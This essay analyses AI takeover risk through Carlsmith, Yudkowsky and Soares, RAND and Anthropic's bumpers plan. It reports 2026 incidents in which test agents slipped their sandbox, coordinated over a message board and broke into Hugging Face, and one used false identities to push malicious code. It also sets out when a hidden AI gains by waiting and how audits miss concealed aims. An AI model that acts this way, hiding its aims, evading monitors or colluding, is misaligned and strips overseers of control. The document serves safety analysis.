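The premise that humans cannot undo a takeover is close to true by definition. If humans regained control after a month, most people would say that the AI had caused a disaster but had not taken over. The premise is safe only because it leaves the harder question, whether an AI would really win, to the first premise.

In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses a review of the book by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus considers an AI victory possible but not inevitable, since the attack might fail and people could then fight back. Mowshowitz thinks this is wrong, but adds that a large chance of an AI victory would be reason enough not to build the system.

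That reply understates how much Marcus's objection matters for counting rounds. If an attempt can fail, humans can survive it and learn from it. Carlsmith notes that there may be no exact point at which an AI gains a decisive advantage, because successive systems could each have a better chance than the last. One participant in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, pointed out that a system with a 10% chance of success might have a reason to try. If it expected its developers to replace it with a more powerful system, this could be its best chance. Nine in ten such attempts would fail and give people a warning.

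A reader replied to Carlsmith with the opposite concern, that humans could lose control even if no AI or set of AIs could seize it. Humans might start a process that they could not stop, or would not stop even if it went badly. Handing ever more research and decisions to AI systems could be such a process. If so, the four kinds of advantage together don't cover every critical occasion.

### How likely failure is each time

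A situation in which a mistake would be irreversible need not be dangerous. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water that might contain a deadly poison. The drinker could not learn from that mistake, and so has to avoid it with every bottle, including the first. People drink anyway because the water is almost certainly safe. If the risk were one in a billion per bottle, someone who drank 100,000 bottles would have a one in 10,000 chance of being poisoned.

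The argument that humans must win every round therefore cannot show by itself that they are likely to lose. That conclusion also requires a reason to think that AI systems would often try to take over. Mowshowitz gives the usual reason, which is that an AI can harm people without hating them. If it pursues almost any goal with enough power, the best way to reach that goal is unlikely to leave room for humans. He thinks earlier systems did not cause this problem because they were too weak for such plans to work.

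Lawfare's December 2025 review of the book found the thesis unproven. It named three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first two largely determine the risk in each round, and the third affects how much people can learn beforehand.

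Carlsmith also warns against treating uncertainty as if it were a throw of the dice. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is scheming, or pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later. The way developers train such systems may never produce scheming. In that case the system would be safe whatever the researchers did, and the 10% would only reflect their lack of knowledge. This kind of uncertainty does not add up over many systems in the way that separate risks do, though Carlsmith still considers it extremely frightening to go ahead with such odds.

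### Copies, situations and new models

A developer may run 1,000 copies of one model at the same time. All the copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, so the risks they pose are not independent. Depending on whether training produced a sound model, all the copies may be safe or all may be dangerous.

Carlsmith counts copies as a single agent if they want the same outcome for the world, but not if each cares about what happens to itself, since their goals would then conflict. He compares them to human clones, who would be rivals if the original person were selfish but would all work for the same thing if that person were an altruist.

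Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would try to take over if it could. The results depend on whether the copies share that chance:

| Case | Chance that at least one copy is dangerous | Chance that at least 100 copies are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies, each with a separate 1% chance | 99.996% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 copies that share a single 1% chance | 1% | 1% |
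| 10 models with separate 1% chances, 1,000 copies of each | 9.6% | 9.6% |

If a single copy could take over, shared weights make humans much safer, because the risk is 1% instead of a near certainty. But if a takeover requires 100 copies to act together, shared weights make humans less safe. If each copy had a separate 1% chance of being dangerous, ten of the 1,000 copies would be dangerous on average, and the other 990 might help to stop them. With shared weights, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are dangerous and none would help.

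Shared weights also make tests more useful. A flaw that researchers find in one copy is present in all of them, so the developer can withdraw or retrain every copy after a single discovery. But any flaw that the tests miss is also present in every copy.

The same weights can behave differently in different situations, however, so each new situation adds a round. A model that is safe in an office might not be safe during a war. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, and that an unsound model would try to take over in one situation out of 1,000. The total risk is about 0.01% after ten new situations, 0.63% after 1,000, and almost 1% after 10,000. It never exceeds 1%, because a sound model stays safe in every situation.

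A new model raises that limit, because its developer may have made a new mistake. If each model has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 9.6% for ten models and 63% for 100. As with the yearly risk of nuclear war, the total risk stays limited only if the risk from each new model falls fast enough.

Treating every new model as a separate round also exaggerates the number of rounds, because developers often use similar methods and data for successive models. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether a method works at all, and 100 models use that method, the total probability is still 1%. Carlsmith goes further and counts a new AI as part of the same agent if an older one trained it to have the same goals.

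Yudkowsky and Soares expect larger differences. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that an AI's mind will probably change a good deal as it becomes superintelligent, and that any smarter successors it creates will probably differ from it internally. If they are right, new models add more rounds, and tests of the old models reveal less about the new ones. If successive models are very similar, both effects are weaker. Counting each new model as a fresh risk is therefore inconsistent with assuming that everything learned from the previous one still applies.

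Whatever its aims, a model adds no round if a thousand copies of it could not take over even by working together. Carlsmith points out that people may not know when the first real occasion for a takeover arrives. Developers may rely on a judgement that their system is too weak to take over, and that judgement can be wrong. He considers relying on such a judgement a critical try of its own, although the judgement concerns the system's abilities and not its aims.

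### First try or last try

Some critics object that the decisive attempt at alignment would be humanity's last, not its first. AI systems became fairly general while still far too weak to defeat humanity, and they have improved in steps. Developers can therefore align many general systems and learn from the results before they build one that could win. Clara Collier made a similar objection to the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. As Mowshowitz summarises it, people will have more than one try if progress is slow and continuous.

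An alignment researcher defended this view in the LessWrong discussion. The researcher expected AI systems to take on work in stages, first as interns, then as senior staff and managers of other AIs. In computer security, they might match a top human expert, then a top team, and later a state's intelligence service. To surprise people at the end, the systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher found this very unlikely, and thought that if humanity failed, it would be because it "had many shots and missed them all".

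Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no number of earlier systems can provide the test that matters. They distinguish "Before", when an AI could not kill everyone, from "After", when it could. They compare the problem to colleagues considering whether to make a man named Bob dictator of their country. The colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him. If he behaved well, his colleagues would learn little about what he would do with command of the army.

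Researchers could try to make a weaker AI believe that it had a real chance to take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that this would only work on an AI unintelligent enough to fall for the trick. Being told about a weapon also differs from having built one and understood it in detail. A training method that works on an AI that researchers can fool may therefore fail on one too intelligent to be fooled.

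Continuous progress therefore does not answer them by itself. One participant in the discussion argued that, however small the steps in between, people still have to apply lessons from harmless failures to a situation where failure is fatal. Another accepted that the two situations differ but denied that this shows a high risk, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. To show that alignment will fail in the new situation, one would have to say which difference causes the failure.

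Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the later AI has a realistic option of winning. An AI that wanted power and understood its position would have good reason to behave well until it could win. How much people can learn from good behaviour depends on how likely a dangerous AI is to hide. Suppose researchers start with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and it then passes all their tests, as a safe model always would. The chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1% if a dangerous model would pass the tests one time in ten, but only to about 9% if a dangerous model would pass nine times in ten.

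The researcher in the discussion expected hidden aims to become visible before an AI could take over. To keep its aims hidden, a model would have to care only about taking over, identify with models that did not yet exist, and wait several generations for one of them to act. An AI with more ordinary bad aims would pursue them earlier, and people would notice. This is plausible for AIs that want many things or plan poorly. The reply was that a superintelligence would not make the obvious mistake of acting too early, and that the clumsy misbehaviour of weaker systems is little evidence of how it would behave.

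In the book's story, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. The researcher also did not believe that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after such a run. Another participant answered that many techniques that improve AI at small scale reportedly fail at large scale. The researcher agreed that this can happen, but expected people to see performance decline as they scaled up.

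The jump in results on AISI's Zero Energy range gives some reason to expect sudden changes in ability. Even if progress is steady on average, a particular task can go from impossible to routine between one model and the next, with few near misses for people to learn from. But the argument about Bob concerns a change in aims, and the jump is no evidence that the models' aims changed.

The researcher accepted that once many models are part of the world's infrastructure, they could cause damage up to human extinction if all of them suddenly turned malicious. This is close to Carlsmith's short-term correlation advantage. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people will have learned enough before then.

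Carlsmith thinks this question should be kept separate from the need to succeed the first time. People sometimes get difficult things right on the first try, as with the Moon landing, because they have learned enough in similar but safer conditions. Researchers can study AIs in experiments and may catch one attempting a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers sometimes succeed without a full test, as with space probes. But those engineers had strong theories to predict how their machines would behave, and Yudkowsky and Soares say AI researchers lack such theories.

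Lessons also take time to learn and apply. A commenter on the 2025 essay *The Problem* estimated that a takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before superintelligence. The commenter also said that such a window makes the analysis much more complicated. Mowshowitz replied to Collier that what people call slow progress is still so fast that it effectively leaves one shot. He expected many clear warnings before then, and thought people were already ignoring them.

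Several participants in the LessWrong discussion shared that concern. One complained that developers patch individual failures without fixing their causes. Another wanted developers to prove that their methods work on current models before building stronger ones, for example by showing that the models almost never delete a user's whole codebase or lie in their written reasoning. But a third warned that researchers who aim for zero failures may mistake a falling failure rate for progress, because the rate could also fall if the remaining failures are harder to detect.

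## The argument that an AI must clear every stage

A takeover would itself be an operation with many stages, so the attacker's dilemma applies to the AI too. A hostile AI would have to do at least four things:

1. Hide its aims while its developers train and test it.
2. Gain resources that people did not mean to give it, such as money, computers or control of machinery.
3. Keep people from discovering what it is doing, or survive the discovery.
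4. Overcome the human response.

On this view, humans need only one effective detection. Failure could also be worse for the AI than for a burglar, because the developer can switch off every copy it controls and retrain the model.

### Hidden aims under repeated tests

During training and testing, an AI with hidden aims switches to the defender's position, because it has to pass every test while the researchers need to catch it only once. Even weak tests add up. If each test has a 20% chance of exposing the AI, it gets through 20 independent tests only about 1% of the time.

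Because researchers have the model's weights, they can also put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time, which no investigator can do with a human suspect. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, after it attacked real computer systems during a test while writing that it believed they were simulated. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

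The 1% figure holds only if the tests' results are independent. If there is a 10% chance that none of the tests can expose the AI's aims, its chance of passing all 20 rises to about 11%, and adding more tests of the same sort barely lowers it. The AI's having to pass every test therefore helps researchers most if the tests work in different ways.

### What extinction would require

In 2025 the research institute RAND published a report on whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarised it in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this using scenarios involving nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They examined only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

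They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. They could not rule out extinction by a pandemic, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis, because some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. But they found it unclear how an AI would help bring this about, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

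In every scenario the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. They also thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

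The four requirements are far from independent, because an AI capable enough to run factories without people is probably also good at persuasion. Giving each requirement a 10% chance and concluding that the danger is one in 10,000 would therefore be a mistake, which Yudkowsky called the multiple stage fallacy.

Extinction is also harder to achieve than takeover. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, replied that an AI that had taken control could have billions of years to carry out its plan. Secrecy matters only while people can still stop the AI, so the third requirement largely disappears after a takeover. RAND's findings are good reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone while people could still resist, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could take away people's ability to resist.

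### Stages against a much more capable system

How well a stage filters depends on the attacker. Ten stages will almost always stop an attacker with a 50% chance of passing each one, but an attacker with a 99% chance at each will pass all ten about 90% of the time. A system far more capable than its opponents might have odds like that.

Some stages depend less on intelligence than others. A more capable AI should find it easier to pass a written test or persuade an official, but intelligence alone cannot make up for a shortage of people to run power stations. According to the RAND report, if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. This would hold back even a superintelligence, though only while machines need human labour. Companies have commercial reasons to build robots to do this work, so people may remove this stage themselves. An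 AI in control of a living population could also have people do the work for it.

Another approach is to strengthen the last stage, by protecting power grids and other important systems so well that an attack fails even if every earlier stage succeeded. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about doing this even against a superintelligence. The approach is attractive because the same defences would work against a criminal or a government that controlled a powerful AI. However, they would have to hold against the strongest attacker anyone has faced, with little chance to test them on a weaker one that uses the same methods.

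### Whether an AI can wait

An AI that can choose when to act might wait until its odds at every stage are good, as a burglar might wait until the owners go on holiday. The stages would then stop few attempts.

Waiting is risky for the AI because it has to stay hidden the whole time. If its developers have a 5% chance of exposing it each month, it has only a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. They may also retrain or replace it for ordinary business reasons.

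Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts today and a 60% chance if it acts in a year. If there is a 50% chance that its developers will replace it before then, waiting gives it a 30% chance overall, so it does better to wait. Acting now is better only if the chance of replacement is above 83%. An AI whose abilities are growing quickly can therefore do better by waiting, even at a large risk of replacement.

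An AI might not mind being replaced if its successor had the same aims, but *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that the AI would have to solve the alignment problem itself, in secret, to be sure that the successor shared them. If alignment is as hard as many researchers fear, an early hostile AI might decide that building a successor was too risky and try to escape instead. The difficulty of alignment, which makes hostile AIs more likely, would then also lead them to act while they are still weak.

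Developers who frequently replace their models may similarly provoke early attempts. Whether the warnings are worth the danger depends on how many attempts people can contain and what they do afterwards.

### Bumpers: catching and correcting

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is a plan for winning by repeated detection. It compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, in which bumpers along the gutters keep a badly aimed ball on course. The plan accepts that researchers will probably not understand alignment well enough in time to get it right by theory. It works as follows:

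1. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless with existing methods.
2. They audit it in many different ways, for example by examining its internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If they see a warning sign, they look for its cause.
4. They go back to a point in training before the problem arose, change the method and try again.
5. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, then release the model and keep monitoring it.

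No single audit has to be reliable. If six independent audits each catch a dangerous model 70% of the time, all six will miss it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Anthropic expected that about half a dozen good methods would be enough for systems at around human-expert level.

The main difficulty is that correction can leave behind exactly what the audits miss. Suppose that in each round of training there is a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model that passes every audit. How far a developer can trust the first model that passes depends on how often training produces a sound one:

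| Chance that training produces a sound model | Dangerous, and the audits catch it | Dangerous, and the audits miss it | Average rounds until a model passes | Chance that the passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.1 | 1% |
| 50% | 49% | 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 5% | 94% | 1% | 17 | 17% |

The chance that the audits miss a dangerous model is the same in every row, but when alignment is hard, far fewer sound models pass alongside the dangerous ones. A developer who has needed many rounds therefore has reason to suspect that the last row applies.

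The table assumes that each round is independent of the ones before. In practice, developers change the training in response to what the audits found, and a change may remove the warning sign without removing its cause. If this raised the share of dangerous models that pass from 1% to 5% in the last row, half of all passing models would be dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged this selection effect and thought that developers with a full set of excellent audits might safely repeat the loop thousands of times, but that with only two or three audits, a handful of repetitions could lead to failure.

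It also proposed that one team deliberately build a misaligned model to get past the audits. If the team succeeds, the audits need work. Failure would be only indirect evidence that the audits are adequate, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Mythos 5 was a partial test of the plan. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as the model's attack on real systems. Anthropic later simulated the situation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic credits part of the general improvement in its recent models to more alignment training, so correction seems to have partly worked, though much of the problem remained. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, and Anthropic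 is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

The audits were also less independent than the six-audit calculation assumes. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the record of the attack, one type would have missed it because it relied on the model's written reasoning, including the claim that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

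Anthropic does not expect bumpers to work on systems that are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. It hopes that by the time such systems exist, aligned AIs of about human level will do much of the research on controlling stronger ones. Success in the later rounds would therefore depend on how well developers had done in the earlier ones.

### From an alert to a shutdown

Even if defenders need only one catch, that catch has several stages. Somebody has to notice the AI's behaviour, understand that it is dangerous, reach a person with the authority to stop it, and get it stopped in time. If people manage each step 80% of the time, they complete all four only 41% of the time.

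OpenAI went through this several times in the summer of 2026. It was testing AI agents on hacking exercises, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly in search of solutions to their exercises. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give these dates:

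- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with the July alert did not grasp what the agents' messages meant.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the exercises. The staff on call advised that nobody had to stop them.
- 5 July: after another alert, responders took the compromised service offline. They repaired it, and the exercises resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents were back on the internet.
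- 19 July: a further alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the exercises. On 20 July it connected the agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.
- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

OpenAI thus noticed the agents' behaviour three times before the break-in, first about six weeks ahead. If these three opportunities had been independent, each with a 41% chance of effective detection, OpenAI would have had a 79% chance of stopping the agents. But they shared a weakness, because the company did not yet see how much the communication between agents mattered.

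The agents also made many mistakes without losing access. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports about 17,600 actions in total, most of which failed. An intruder who had to start again after each failure would have made no progress.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, and disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had worked out that autonomous agents were responsible, but did not say whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected, and learned only three days later that the agents were its own.

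*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which this kind of uncertainty mattered. Participants advised the American president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if an AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. The exercise's designers had chosen how far it spread, so this is a reason to respond early but not evidence that a real AI would spread as widely.

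### The AISI and Anthropic incidents

AISI responded faster to an incident of its own two weeks after the break-in. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

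On the morning of 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and within about an hour it had stopped every run. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident a week earlier, which may have made AISI's staff more ready to act. But their general monitoring wasn't designed for watching agents, and it took up to three days to pick up the behaviour. The software project was protected by its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

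Anthropic did not notice its own incidents while they were happening. In four cases, its models gained access to other organisations' systems because a testing partner's exercises were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August in records that the first search had left out.

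| Incident | Who noticed | How soon | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents communicate and reach the internet, from May | OpenAI staff and monitoring | About two weeks after the first message | Repairs in July, then the exercises resumed |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Within days | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and began shutting the models down |
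| AISI's runs, 25–28 July | AISI's security team, and a maintainer | Up to three days | AISI stopped all runs within about an hour |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, from January | Anthropic, by searching old records | About seven months in the slowest case | Disclosure, new tests and monitors |

In one of Anthropic's cases, the model had concluded that it was working on a copy of the internet, and it stopped the attack when it realised that this was wrong. But when researchers restarted it from earlier points, it usually kept going, so Anthropic considers it lucky that the model stopped.

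### Pauses and new rules

As well as making repairs, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI described the cost and the delay as significant. This is some evidence that a company will give up valuable time after a serious warning, although the pause came after the agents had harmed another company.

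OpenAI also now requires staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the exercises continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop them. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's rule sets such a threshold, but it applies only within OpenAI.

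OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had such monitors at the time but had not applied them to these exercises. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alert of 27 June.

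### How far the incidents bear on a takeover

None of these incidents was an attempt to take over. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on their exercises, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task they were given. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written before the July incidents, said that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks. But METR knew of none, outside artificial scenarios, that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

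The incidents are therefore better evidence about the human defenders, because they involved real alerts and real staff who had to decide what to do. An AI planning a takeover would have more reason to avoid attention than these agents did, so people would probably take longer to notice it. On the other hand, the testers had switched off many of the safeguards used in the public versions. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

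The Hugging Face case also bears on Carlsmith's question of whether many AIs would act together. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the case, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided the work and shared what they found, although nobody had told them to. But some agents refused on ethical grounds, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data. Agents with the same weights behaved differently depending on what they had read and been asked to do. The attack succeeded without the dissenters, so humans could hardly have relied on them to prevent it.

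Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. OpenAI limited the review by METR and Redwood to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes all three early warnings, so the account of how OpenAI handled them comes from OpenAI itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation should establish, including whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

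We don't know how many cases went unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after the July attack Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, so at least some developers found more cases when they looked. Anthropic has made the widest search. It scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no further incident as serious as the four it knew about. That is reassuring about one company's models and one kind of misbehaviour, but a search for unauthorised internet access would not find a model that had hidden its aims and not yet acted on them.
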